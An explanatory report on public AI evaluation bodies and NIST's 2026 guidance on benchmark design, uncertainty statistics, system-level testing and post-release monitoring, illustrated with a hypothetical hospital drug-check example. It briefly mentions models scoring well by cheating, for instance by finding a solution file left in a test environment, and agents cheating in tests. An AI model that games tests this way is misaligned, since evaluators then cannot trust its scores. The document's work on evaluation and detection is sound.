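# Government efforts to develop AI metrics and evaluation standards, and the resources they need

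## What AI metrics and evaluation standards are, and which public bodies work on them

AI metrics are quantities that represent some property of an AI system, such as the share of questions it answers correctly. Evaluation standards are agreed procedures for obtaining these quantities, so that two teams testing the same system get comparable results. Since 2023, several governments have created public bodies to work on both, mostly for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. The best known are the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and a testing center inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement agency of the US Department of Commerce. They test models, write advice for other testers and help turn methods into formal standards. Apart from the European Union's AI Office, these bodies cannot compel companies to do anything.

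### From a claim to a number

A claim that a new model "can help an attacker break into a company network" can't be measured until its terms are defined. The attacker might be a student or a professional crew. The company might have staff watching the network day and night, or nobody at all. Breaking in might mean reading one employee's email or taking control of the central server. "Help" might mean that the model does the whole job itself, or that a person gets further with the model than they would with a search engine. Researchers call this second kind of help uplift, and a model may give a novice a lot of it but an expert none.

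Testers call the property they settle on the measurement construct. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises defining the construct before testing starts, stating what the definition leaves out, and measuring the construct's components separately. For a break-in to a computer network, the components might be finding a weak machine, getting into it, and moving from there to the machines that matter. The International Network began in November 2024 and brings together nine countries and the EU.

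Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the property it is said to measure. A multiple-choice quiz on computer security would be cheap to run and any laboratory could repeat it, but it would be a poor test of whether a model can carry out an attack, because a model can know an attack's name without being able to carry it out. The International Network warns that automating scoring pushes testers towards whatever a machine can score easily. That pressure can lead them to choose a quiz of this kind.

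The glossary of NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Measurement and Evaluation* (2021), a draft on the agency's work in this area, defines a metric roughly as a mathematical function from a system's possible outputs to numbers or categories. Here the outputs are records of attempted break-ins. The simplest metric gives each attempt a 1 if the model reached the target and a 0 if it did not, and takes the average. Another is the probability that the model succeeds at least once in k attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, this is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. With p = 0.2 and ten attempts, that is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.89. So two accurate reports on the same model and the same network can give 20% and 89%. The higher figure is more relevant when an attacker can keep trying unnoticed, and the lower one when the first failed attempt sets off an alarm.

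Uplift needs a different metric again: the success rate of people who have the model, minus the success rate of similar people who do not. That means recruiting human participants and deciding what the second group may use instead. Official US advice on how to do this is very new. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invites comments on a first public draft, published on 24 November 2026, until 22 February. ("SI" is short for "super intelligence", NIST's replacement for "AI" since that autumn.)

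A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as forty simulated company networks with one target file hidden in each. An evaluation is the whole testing procedure, from posing the question to interpreting the result. Official usage is not settled. NIST used "evaluation" in 2021 for a complete set of experiments with its documentation, data, metrics and analysis. The International Network uses the word for a set of tasks presented to a model, while noting that others call this a benchmark. An announcement that an institute "ran twelve evaluations" could therefore mean twelve investigations or twelve sets of tasks. The wider sense is more useful for reproducing a result, because much of what affects the score is outside the benchmark.

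The International Network lists what a tester should fix and write down:

- the version of the model, and the provider that runs it, since providers may serve the same model with different capabilities
- the prompt, and the settings that control randomness and how long the model reasons
- whether the developer's safeguards were on or off, and any attempts to get around them
- the number of attempts per task and the rule for combining them
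- the version of the test code, and full logs of what the model did

For the break-in claim, the safeguards may matter most, because a test with safeguards on largely measures how reliably the model refuses, while a test with them off comes closer to measuring what the model can do. The logs matter because a model can score well by cheating, for instance by finding a solution file left in the test environment, and a table of averages would not reveal this. Even with careful records and the randomness setting at zero, outputs vary somewhat between runs, partly because of how providers process requests in batches.

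In NIST AI 800-3, a report on statistical methods, NIST asks testers to state whether a score estimates accuracy on the benchmark itself or generalized accuracy beyond it. For example, a test might show that an AI system got into 12 of 40 networks. Concluding that it would get into about 30% of similar networks is an inference with more uncertainty, though this is usually what people want to know.

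The original claim that the model "can help an attacker break into a company network" might now read "with safeguards off and ten attempts per network, the model reached the target at least once in 12 of 40 simulated, undefended networks." This claim is much narrower, but another team could check it. The benchmark alone cannot establish external validity, meaning whether the result holds for a real company with real defenders.

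Good evaluation practice can become official in several ways. A guideline is voluntary advice from a public body. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft guideline, NIST AI 800-2, and noted that consistent evaluation practices "are only beginning to emerge". A consensus standard is a document that members of a standards organisation formally agree on. It is also voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. For example, a bank could refuse to buy a model without a break-in score obtained in the standard way. A harmonised standard is a European standard requested by the European Commission. Its use is optional, but companies that follow it are presumed to comply with the corresponding requirements of EU law.

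### Why governments took this on

The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the founding paper of what is now UK AISI, makes the fullest case for a government role. It argues that developers may do their own safety research, but "there is no common standard in quality or consistency". At the time, only a few private organisations were evaluating the most advanced systems. Companies did most of this work on their own systems, and neither governments nor other outsiders could verify the results. The paper also argues that some national security questions require very sensitive knowledge, and that only governments can run tests that depend on it.

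The lack of a common standard means that somebody should write shared methods and check the companies' results, but a university group or private auditor with good access could do a fair part of that. The International Network addresses its 2026 guidance to third-party evaluators. The argument from secrecy is narrower but harder to answer, because no university can write a test for whether a model can find a kind of weakness that only an intelligence agency knows about. The UK government also wanted evaluations "independent of commercial pressures", which would be hard for a private auditor to promise if it depends on fees from AI companies.

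The United States already had an agency for this work, NIST. It dates its AI testing to the late 1960s, when it began evaluating automated fingerprint identification. By 2021 it had run hundreds of evaluations of thousands of systems, in fields such as speech, face recognition, document search and robotics. NIST aims to specify the property to be measured, choose a metric, apply it to real systems and publish the results with the data. In one project, TrojAI, research teams submit software for detecting malicious behaviour planted in AI models, and NIST scores the software on data the teams cannot see. Congress has also tasked NIST by statute with advancing research on measuring AI, including testing methods and standards.

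The precedent applies only partly to AI as a whole. A fingerprint matcher performs one task, and every pair of prints has a right answer. NIST's tests had mostly concerned accuracy and robustness, and the agency wrote in 2021 that it did not believe a single meaningful metric or method could cover all of AI. In keeping with that view, NIST (2026) announced a framework in August 2026 for test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV), its term for the activities that check whether a system does what it should. Users can adapt the framework to their own field, since requirements and methods vary widely between fields.

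### The bodies

| Body | Founded | Parent | Earlier names | Legal powers over AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST Information Technology Laboratory (US) | Part of NIST, which dates from 1901 | Department of Commerce | – | None |
| Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, CAISSI (US) | November 2023 | NIST, Department of Commerce | US AI Safety Institute; Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | None |
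| AI Security Institute (UK) | November 2023 | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | Frontier AI Taskforce; AI Safety Institute | None |
| European AI Office (EU) | January 2024 | European Commission | – | Yes, under the EU's AI Act |
| Japan AI Safety Institute | February 2024 | Information-technology Promotion Agency, under the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry | – | None |
| Singapore AI Safety Institute | May 2024 | Ministry of Digital Development and Information; Nanyang Technological University hosts it | Digital Trust Centre | None |
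| Korea AI Safety Institute | November 2024 | Ministry of Science and ICT, through a state research institute | – | None |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | November 2024 | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada | – | None |

Unlike the other bodies, the European AI Office enforces a law as well as studying models. The International Network notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to demonstrate validity and reproducibility. Sharing models with the US government is "purely voluntary", according to *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, although most major developers have signed testing agreements.

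The names cause some confusion. The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute on 1 November 2023. On 3 June 2025, under President Trump, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) renamed it CAISI, which is also the Canadian institute's abbreviation. It became CAISSI in autumn 2026, following a September executive order on the term "super intelligence", discussed in Talking Points Memo's *Trump’s Move to Rename Artificial Intelligence to ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026). The British body began as the Frontier AI Taskforce in April 2023, became the AI Safety Institute that November and took its present name in February 2025.

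Within NIST, the Information Technology Laboratory and the center split the work. In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) assigned the center, then still called CAISI, evaluations of frontier models, national security tests and guidelines for evaluators. The laboratory works on measuring how trustworthy AI systems are in general. NIST also prepares "zero drafts", early texts that it intends to give standards organisations as a starting point.

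### What the bodies promised

The US and UK institutes announced their aims within days of each other. The US aims appear in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023), and the UK aims are in the UK institute's founding paper. The two sets overlap enough to combine into one list, and it will be possible to check later whether each aim was met.

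1. Test advanced models. The US institute was to evaluate "the most advanced AI models". The UK institute named four early priorities: capabilities that criminals or attackers could misuse, harm to society, weak safeguards, and loss of human control. Published results on named models would be evidence here.
2. Develop evaluation methods. The UK institute planned research on what evaluations can and cannot support, including the problem of testers who underestimate a system. The US institute promised test environments for researchers. Its consortium of outside organisations was to help establish "a new measurement science", according to ANSI's *NIST Issues Call for Participants in New AI Safety Consortium* (2023). The check is whether outsiders can use the methods.
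3. Publish guidance. The US institute was to facilitate standards for the safety, security and testing of models, and to develop standards for authenticating AI-generated content. The UK government spoke more loosely of supporting standardisation and best practice. A finished document counts for more than a draft.
4. Coordinate abroad. Each government planned to work with partner institutes in other countries. Joint tests and shared methods would show that this went beyond meetings.

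The UK government also said that its institute would not be a regulator, would not declare any system "safe" and would not be responsible for decisions to release a model. Its evaluations were not to be pass/fail tests. The institute can therefore fairly be judged on whether it warned about a risky model, but not on whether the model was released.

The AI Security Institute now says it tests leading systems before release, informs policymakers in the UK and allied governments, and researches solutions. One of its research questions is how much AI systems can assist with cyber attacks, a more general version of the break-in claim.

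The US center's present tasks, as they stand in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, are:

- to develop guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and to help industry write voluntary standards
- to sign voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators, and to lead unclassified tests for national security risks, above all in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons
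- to assess the capabilities of American and adversary systems, the adoption of foreign ones and the state of international competition
- to look for security holes, backdoors and foreign influence in adversaries' systems
- to coordinate evaluations with the defense, energy and homeland security departments, the intelligence agencies and the White House science office
- to represent US interests abroad against regulation it considers burdensome, and to secure American dominance of international standards

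The argument from secrecy applies only to a limited extent to the center's own tests, because they are described as "unclassified". For specialist knowledge, the center relies on other agencies through TRAINS, a taskforce it chairs whose members include the National Security Agency and the Department of Energy, according to NIST's March presentation.

This list keeps all four founding aims in some form, but the emphasis has changed. It no longer includes standards for authenticating AI-generated content, and half of its items now involve rivalry with other countries, which was absent from the tasks announced in 2023. The change dates from June 2025, when the U.S. Department of Commerce gave CAISI nearly the same six tasks. Apart from the switch from "AI" to "SI", the main difference is that the 2025 version twice named the Information Technology Laboratory as the center's partner on standards,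 while the current one mentions only "NIST staff".

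## How NIST tells evaluators to design a test and compute its uncertainty

NIST's 2026 publications on measuring AI include the draft on uplift tests and four documents of wider scope. NIST AI 800-2 guides evaluators through an automated benchmark test, and NIST AI 800-3 covers the statistics behind the score. NIST AI 200-2 covers testing a whole AI system in the setting where people will use it. NIST AI 800-4 reports on the difficulty of measuring systems after release. All four are voluntary, and the two that give a procedure, 800-2 and 200-2, are still drafts.

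One hypothetical example can illustrate all of them. A hospital wants a language model to check whether any drugs on a patient's prescription list are dangerous together. Two vendors offer such a model, and the hospital's pharmacists must determine which is better and whether either is good enough to use.

### From the objective to the report

NIST wrote 800-2 for technical staff at organisations that build, deploy or independently test AI. It covers only benchmark tests that software can run and score. NIST says such tests cannot meet every objective but may be especially useful to evaluators who are short of time, expertise or money. The draft has three parts: choosing the objective and the benchmark, running the test, and analysing and reporting the results.

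The evaluator starts by writing down an objective. According to Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, the objective should state what the result is for and which underlying property the test is meant to measure. For the hospital, the result will inform a decision to buy, and the property is the ability to recognise dangerous combinations in real patients' prescriptions. The objective also determines whether average or worst-case performance matters more. A model that misses one dangerous combination in fifty does very well on average, but it is no use if the ones it misses are lethal. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) notes that NIST lists worst-case measurement as an "emerging" practice.

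When evaluators choose the tasks, NIST wants them to record what each benchmark measures, and whether it measures the target directly or serves as a proxy. A published set of pharmacy exam questions would be a proxy. It would also carry a risk of contamination, since the vendors' models may have seen the questions and answers in training. Two hundred anonymised lists from the hospital's own files, each with a verdict from senior pharmacists, would measure the target much more directly but take weeks to prepare. According to Smith, NIST considers automated benchmarks best for tasks that are structured, verifiable and stable over time. Checking whether two drugs interact is such a task, but the hospital would need another kind of test to judge whether the warning is clear enough for a tired doctor.

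A test using the two hundred lists may still measure the wrong thing. If most of the dangerous lists include the blood thinner warfarin, a model could score well by objecting to warfarin every time. Such a test would lack construct validity, which Keller, Steed and Bergman, three of the center's staff, put first in their list of open problems in *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*. They write, "Many evaluations of AI systems do not precisely articulate what has been measured". Their example is a claim about a model's mathematical reasoning that rests only on its accuracy at answering maths problems. They offer no procedure for ensuring that a test measures what it is claimed to measure, and list how to do so as a question for research.

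Academic advice is a little more concrete here. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of language model benchmarks, recommends defining the phenomenon, measuring only that phenomenon, building a representative set of tasks, analysing the errors and justifying the test's construct validity. An error analysis would probably expose the warfarin trick, because nearly all of the model's false alarms would involve the same drug. NIST's documentation rules would make the hospital write down its reasoning so that others could criticise it, but they can't ensure that the reasoning is good.

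Keller and colleagues raise several other open questions that bear on the hospital's choice, including how well tests before deployment predict what happens afterwards and when an evaluator can rely on one AI model to grade another. They also criticize many evaluations for having no human baseline. A model that scores 70% is doing better than pharmacists in a hurry if they get 60% of the same lists right, but much worse if they get 98%.

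Then the evaluator runs the model. NIST's principles for designing the protocol, as Princeton University lists them, are comparability, external validity, cost control and performance optimization, the last of which means getting a model to do its best. These can conflict. If both vendors' models get the same prompt, the comparison is clean, but the prompt may suit one of them better. Tuning a prompt for each model costs more, and part of any difference may then come from the tuning. Internet access is a harder choice still, and Smith reports that NIST singles it out as particularly consequential. Pharmacists look things up, so a model with access works under more realistic conditions, but it may also find the answers online. (The center has written separately about how agents cheat in tests, according to NIST's *CAISI Research Blog*.)

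The draft also includes a practice on debugging, and two of the commenters gave evidence that evaluators need it. The Princeton researchers found grading errors in τ-bench, a benchmark of customer service tasks. An agent that confidently and correctly solved a task with a faulty answer key was scored as overconfident. On a subset of tasks without known errors, nearly every agent's predictability score improved. The *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), from the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) and 17 other civil society groups, describes a trial of the draft on models that recommend houses to buyers. The alliance used automated scoring, but manual checks of the raw data found hallucinations and prompt template failures that it had missed. The hospital would likewise benefit from having a pharmacist read some of the transcripts.

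NIST recommends that when evaluators report results, they give the uncertainty of each score and consider results for single test items alongside the totals. It describes releasing full transcripts as an emerging practice. It also asks evaluators to qualify their claims. For example, they could write that "the model judged 70% of 200 lists from one hospital correctly, without internet access", but claiming from this result that "the model is accurate enough for prescribing" would go well beyond the evidence.

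### Two meanings of 70%

Suppose the pharmacists run the first vendor's model ten times on each of their 200 lists. The model is right 95% of the time on each of the 100 easy lists and 45% of the time on each of the other 100, so its score is 70%.

That figure can estimate benchmark accuracy, which is accuracy on these 200 lists, or generalized accuracy, which is accuracy on the much larger class of lists that the pharmacists might have pulled from the files. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3), by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), works out the uncertainty of each separately. Evaluators often report a single average without saying which of the two it estimates. The average is a fair estimate of both, but the error bar depends on which one is meant.

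This is why NIST wants evaluators to adopt an explicit statistical model, in other words to write down how they think the answers come about and what they are treating as fixed. Suppose the model gets list i right with probability pᵢ. There are n lists and k runs of each, and the runs are independent. In ordinary textbook notation:

- Benchmark accuracy = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n
- Generalized accuracy = the expected value of p for a new list from the same class

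The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the quantity it estimates. Two kinds of luck contribute to it. The model may do better or worse than usual on a given run, and the pharmacists may have happened to pick easy or hard lists. Let w be the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), which captures the variation between runs on the same list, and let b be the variance of pᵢ from one list to another. Then:

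- Standard error for benchmark accuracy = √(w / nk)
- Standard error for generalized accuracy = √(b / n + w / nk)

The first formula has no b in it, because nobody sampled anything: these 200 lists are the whole subject. For the hospital's figures, the arithmetic is:

- w = (0.95 × 0.05 + 0.45 × 0.55) / 2 = (0.0475 + 0.2475) / 2 = 0.1475
- b = ((0.95 − 0.70)² + (0.45 − 0.70)²) / 2 = 0.0625
- For these 200 lists: √(0.1475 / 2,000) = 0.0086, or about 0.9 points
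- For the wider class: √(0.0625 / 200 + 0.1475 / 2,000) = √(0.0003125 + 0.0000738) = 0.0197, or about 2.0 points

The same 2,000 answers give a score of 70%, with an error of 0.9 points for these 200 lists or 2.0 points for similar lists in general. The hospital needs the larger figure because it already knows the right answers for the 200 lists and will only use the model on new ones.

A common shortcut is to take each list's score over its ten runs, compute the standard deviation of the 200 scores and divide it by √200. Here this gives 0.278 / 14.14, which is 2.0 points again. NIST's *New Report*, the agency's summary of 800-3, explains that the shortcut is valid for generalized accuracy but makes the intervals for benchmark accuracy too wide. A worse mistake would be to treat the 2,000 answers as coming from 2,000 separate lists. The error would then appear to be √(0.7 × 0.3 / 2,000),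 or 1.0 points, which is half the actual error for the wider class.

The formulas also help evaluators plan a test. More runs on the same lists shrink only the term containing w. With unlimited runs, the error for the 200 lists would fall to zero, but the error for the wider class would never fall below √(0.0625 / 200), or 1.8 points. If the pharmacists could collect 2,000 lists and run each one once, the same number of answers would bring that error down to 1.0 points. In practice, new lists take the pharmacists' time and new runs take only computing, which may be why evaluators are tempted to add runs, even though the precision they gain is less useful.

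### What happens to a 3-point lead

The second vendor's model scores 73% on the same 200 lists, and its results vary similarly. The vendor advertises a 3-point lead.

For two independent estimates, the standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of the squared standard errors. On the 200 lists themselves, this is √(0.86² + 0.86²), or 1.2 points. A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either way, so the lead is between 0.6 and 5.4 points, and the second model is better on these lists. For the wider class, the same formula gives a standard error of √(1.97² + 1.97²), or 2.8 points, and the interval runs from −2.4 to 8.4. The second model might be a good deal better on other patients' lists, or slightly worse.

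That calculation overstates the uncertainty if both models tend to do worse on the same lists. An unusually hard selection of lists would then lower both scores, and some of that error would cancel out of the difference. If the models' success rates per list have a correlation of 0.5, the error of the difference falls to 2.1 points and the interval narrows to between −1.2 and 7.2, which still includes zero. The correlation would have to be higher than about 0.86 for the interval to exclude zero. The hospital needs both models' results on each list to estimate the correlation, so if a vendor publishes only its total score, the hospital can't tell whether the lead is more than chance.

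### What NIST's own data showed

Keller and colleagues tested their approach on simulated data and on 22 frontier models, using three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (hard science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks), and Global-MMLU Lite (questions in several languages). On GPQA-Diamond, the intervals for generalized accuracy were wider than those for benchmark accuracy. Some pairs of models differed significantly on the benchmark but not on the wider class of questions, which is the same problem the hospital has with its two vendors.

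The report also tries out a more ambitious method, the generalized linear mixed model (GLMM). Researchers in other fields use it routinely, but AI evaluators seldom do. A simple version gives each AI model an ability a and each question a difficulty d, and assumes that

log(p / (1 − p)) = a − d

where the difficulties follow a bell curve. The evaluator fits all the answers at once and reads generalized accuracy off the fitted curve. In NIST's data, GLMMs gave much the same estimates of accuracy as plain averages, with narrower intervals.

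The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions. One is that the lists' values on this scale roughly follow a bell curve, which the hospital's lists would not, because the easy ones are at 2.9 and the hard ones at −0.2, with nothing in between. A GLMM gives an evaluator some ways to notice such a misfit, but a small hospital would probably be safer with the plain formulas. All three of NIST's benchmarks also consist of fairly short questions, so the results don't show how well the method works for long tasks.

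The analysis also produced findings about the questions themselves, which may be more useful than the narrower intervals. Chemistry questions in GPQA-Diamond were especially hard for the 22 models, and the question writers' difficulty labels had little to do with how hard the questions were for the models. Either different things are hard for people and for models, or the labels are wrong, and anyone who chooses "expert-level" questions to challenge a model should want to know which.

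NIST gives another example from BIG-Bench Hard. A set of models averaged roughly 83% on each of two tasks, one with word problems about small tables of data and one about whether a logical argument is valid. On the table problems, the models tended to get a given question right every time or wrong every time. On the logic problems, they were more likely to answer the same question correctly on one run and incorrectly on the next. A user can work around the first kind of failure by finding out which questions cause it. The second kind is harder to avoid because a model that answers a question correctly once may still get it wrong later.

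### Testing the whole system

A model's score on prescription lists doesn't measure what pharmacists will do with its warnings. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), the announcement of draft NIST AI 200-2, describes a method for building a test around an organisation's own goals. The finished test is a set of Events and Tools that produce data on Blocks, which stand for the things the organisation wants to measure.

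The framework has four stages, which Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, gives in order. The hospital might go through them like this (the details and figures are made up):

1. **Articulate and organize.** The hospital decides that it wants fewer dangerous combinations to reach patients, without adding more than a minute of a pharmacist's time per prescription. Its medication safety committee will use the results to decide on the purchase.
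2. **Define and construct.** The committee chooses its Blocks: missed combinations, false alarms, time spent, and whether pharmacists act on the warnings. It plans three Events. One is the benchmark of 200 lists, another is an afternoon in which staff try to confuse the model with misspelled drug names, and the last is a month's trial on two wards. The Tools include a scoring script, the time stamps in the records system and a questionnaire.
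3. **Apply and measure.** Staff run the Events. The model scores 70% on the benchmark. On the wards it raises 400 warnings, and the pharmacists dismiss 340 of them within a few seconds.
4. **Synthesize and interrogate.** The committee asks what the results support when it puts them together. A second look at the 340 dismissed warnings finds that 9 were right. The pharmacists had seen so many false alarms that they had stopped reading. The committee asks the vendor to show only severe warnings, and repeats the trial before it buys anything.

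The benchmark alone would have missed this because it included no pharmacists. It also would have been easy to game. If the contract depended on the 200 lists, the vendor would have a reason to tune its model to similar lists. Marks reports that NIST's draft discusses Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure can stop being a good one when it becomes a target. NIST advises evaluators to combine several kinds of test, including some under real conditions.

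Marks, a risk consultant, praises the framework for having no standard list of tests that every system must pass. In his experience, organisations become good at completing assessments without learning whether they have assessed the right risk. That is a fair point about compliance departments, but he does not consider that a second hospital with different goals would choose different Blocks and Events, and nobody could compare the two results. NIST's framework is a good way for one buyer to reach a decision, but it does little for the older aim of letting two teams get comparable numbers.

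### After release

Suppose the hospital buys the model, and a few months later the vendor updates it and doctors begin to prescribe a new class of drugs. The test results no longer describe how the system performs on the wards. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4; Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) covers this stage, after deployment. The center held three workshops in April and May 2025 with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies, and reviewed 87 papers. Two reviewers then sorted the workshop comments by theme. The report is good evidence of what practitioners find difficult, but it cannot show how often deployed systems go wrong.

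Rao and colleagues divide monitoring into six categories. For the hospital, these would be functionality (whether the model still catches dangerous combinations), operations (whether the service stays up), human factors (how pharmacists and the model work together, including the problem of the 340 dismissed warnings), security (whether anyone can attack or misuse the model), compliance (whether it meets legal requirements), and large-scale impacts (how it affects people's wellbeing broadly). Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop discussion than of the papers, while security got more attention in the papers. Rao and colleagues suggest that research on human factors may be lagging behind what practitioners need.

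The most basic complaint was that there were no trusted guidelines. "It's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how", one participant said. Others wanted to know what to do after detecting an anomaly. The right metrics depend heavily on how a system is used, so it is hard to build monitoring tools that many organisations can share.

Checking answers is also harder after release, because new prescriptions don't come with verdicts from senior pharmacists as the benchmark's did. According to the papers in the review, correct labels for live data are often late, costly or missing. The hospital could have a pharmacist check a random sample every week, but that would cost money, and participants named cost as a reason organisations avoid monitoring. Participants also had trouble hiring people qualified to do it.

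Some obstacles lie outside the hospital's control. The vendor may not disclose what it changed in an update, and the hospital may be unable to share its records with the vendor because they contain patient data. Participants saw few incentives for companies to report incidents. Better statistical advice would not remove any of these obstacles, and a voluntary guideline could do so only if vendors and customers wrote it into their contracts.

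### Drafts, objections and use

By early December 2026, eight months after the comment period ended, NIST had not listed a final version of 800-2 among the center's publications. The status of each document at that time is shown below.

| Document | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 800-2 | Automated benchmark tests | Initial draft, January 2026; comments closed 31 March |
| NIST AI 800-3 | Statistics for benchmark results | Finished report, February 2026 |
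| NIST AI 800-4 | Monitoring after release | Finished report, March 2026 |
| NIST AI 200-2 | TEVV-Athlon framework | Initial draft, August 2026; comments closed 6 October |
| NIST SP 2400-801 | Uplift tests | Initial draft, November 2026; comments open until 22 February 2027 |

The documents NIST has finished here are research reports, and those that offer evaluators a set of practices or a procedure are all still first drafts.

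The center said it did not plan to publish the comments on 800-2, so the only public ones are those the commenters posted themselves. The three commenters covered here mostly welcome the draft and want it to do more.

The Princeton researchers object that NIST's draft concentrates on capability and neglects reliability. They tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs, with five runs per task and twelve measures of reliability. Among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily but reliability improved only slightly. They therefore want repeated runs to be a basic requirement, whereas the draft makes them a setting that evaluators weigh against cost.

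NIST's own statistics support part of this. Suppose one model always gets the same 140 of the 200 lists right and always fails on the other 60, while another has a 70% chance of getting each list right. Both average 70%, but w is zero and b is 0.21 for the first model, while w is 0.21 and b is zero for the second. The hospital could use the first model safely once it knew which lists to keep from it, but the second could fail on any list. An evaluator needs repeated runs to tell the models apart, and can then do so with the method in 800-3. That method does not cover the researchers' other concerns, such as how severe a failure is or whether a model can detect when it is likely to be wrong. The researchers describe their results as preliminary, the newest models they studied are about a year old, and the results come from a framework they are asking NIST to adopt. The case for repeated runs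 does not depend on their data.

NFHA and its co-signers object to how much the draft leaves to the evaluator. In the housing trial, the highest-stakes decisions came in the first step, when the testers decided what to measure. If nobody thinks to check whether a model steers buyers of different races towards different neighbourhoods, even a carefully run test will miss it. The groups want NIST to add explicit tests for discrimination, set stricter expectations for fields such as housing, lending and health care, and pay for benchmarks in those fields. Several requests use the words "require" and "mandatory", which do not fit a voluntary guideline. NIST could also reply that 800-2 covers method and leaves objectives to users, but that would largely concede the groups' point, because the draft would then be least specific about the step where their evidence suggests mistakes do the most harm.

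A third commenter, The Box Commons, points out in its *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) that evaluation results increasingly inform certification, regulatory compliance and insurance decisions. It asks NIST to consider readers without technical training.

There is little evidence that evaluators follow any of this. The alliance's housing exercise is a real trial of 800-2, but it is one case and was done to prepare a comment. The July guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026) cites the draft, so the draft has at least influenced other governments' advice. Nobody seems to have compared a sample of published evaluations with the practices in 800-2. An inexpensive study could count how many reports give an error bar, how many say which kind of accuracy it refers to, and how many publish results item by item. A good result would be hard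 to interpret, because some evaluators would be following the practices without having read the draft. NIST says the practices reflect the center's experience of evaluating models with leading US AI organisations, and it asked commenters which of them were already established.

### Whether general guidance can keep up with agents

Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks in many steps, such as running programs, searching the web or sending messages. NIST intends 800-2 to cover agents as well as ordinary language models, and much of it does apply to agents. Evaluators still have to say what the test measures, record the settings and read the transcripts.

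Other parts of the draft fit agents less well. Automated benchmarks suit stable tasks with checkable results, but an agent may work on websites that change every week and reach an acceptable result by a route no one foresaw. The Princeton researchers found that agents often coped well with technical faults, such as a service that timed out, but could fail when a user reworded a request. An evaluator who follows the draft and uses one fixed prompt for all models would miss this unless they also varied the wording.

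Results for agents are also less certain because the tasks are expensive to build and run, so evaluators have fewer of them. The model in the earlier example that broke into 12 of 40 simulated networks has a success rate of 30%. If the 40 networks stand for a wider class, the standard error is √(0.3 × 0.7 / 40), or 7.2 points, and the 95% interval runs from about 16% to 44%. If two such models were 3 points apart and each faced its own set of networks, the evaluator would need about 1,800 networks per model before the interval for the lead excluded zero. Guidelines can't supply those networks, but they can stop evaluators from announcing a lead when the interval includes zero.

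NIST has started separate work on agents. In an April presentation, NIST (2026) listed an AI Agent Standards Initiative and research on measuring agents among its projects. In July, members of the International Network met in Seoul and discussed open questions in evaluating agents, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

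NIST's advice may also go out of date before it can be revised. Rao and colleagues quote other researchers' warning that "standards produced today are unlikely to be sufficient in a year". Their report came out ten months after the last workshop, by which time four of its eight authors had left NIST. While 800-2 remained a draft, the center assessed at least two new Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. The advice to define the property and report the uncertainty comes from a much older science of measurement, so it will stay useful longer than advice on particular settings and tools. NIST would have to revise the advice on settings and tools far faster than it has been producing the first edition.

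## The test tools and test data that governments have built

Keeping full logs, repeating runs and recording every setting is a lot of work for a team that writes its own test software. UK AISI has written software that automates much of this work. Its main tool is Inspect, a framework for testing language models, which it released as open source in April 2024.

### How a test runs in Inspect

An evaluation in Inspect is called a task, and it has a dataset, a solver and a scorer. One example in UK AISI's documentation tests whether a model can keep track of what the people in a story know. In one of the stories, Hannah and Noah are on a patio with a sweater in a bucket. Noah leaves, Hannah moves the sweater to the pantry, and the model has to say where Hannah will look for it. The question passes through Inspect like this:

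1. The dataset supplies a sample, which consists of the story and question (the input) and the right answer, "pantry" (the target).
2. The solver gets an answer out of the model. The simplest solver sends the input and collects the reply. The one in this example asks the model to reason step by step, collects its answer, and then has the model criticise that answer and improve it.
3. The scorer compares the answer with the target. The model might write a whole sentence about where Hannah put the sweater, so a language model does the marking.
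4. Inspect saves a log of the run, which the evaluator can open in a viewer and read question by question.

The evaluator starts all this with one command that names the task and the model, and only has to change the model's name to test another one.

Tests of agents follow the same steps. One example is a capture-the-flag challenge, a security exercise in which the player has to find a secret string (the "flag"). The solver is a loop in which the model issues a command, a sandbox (an isolated computer set up for the test) runs it, and the model receives the output before issuing the next command. The scorer then checks the string.

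UK AISI has since added other tools. One of them, optstop, keeps running a test where the scores are uncertain and stops where they are precise enough, avoiding runs that would barely narrow the error bar. The institute says it began releasing parts of the software behind its own evaluations in June 2026 as an "Engineering Playbook", which it showed to other members of the International Network in Seoul the following month.

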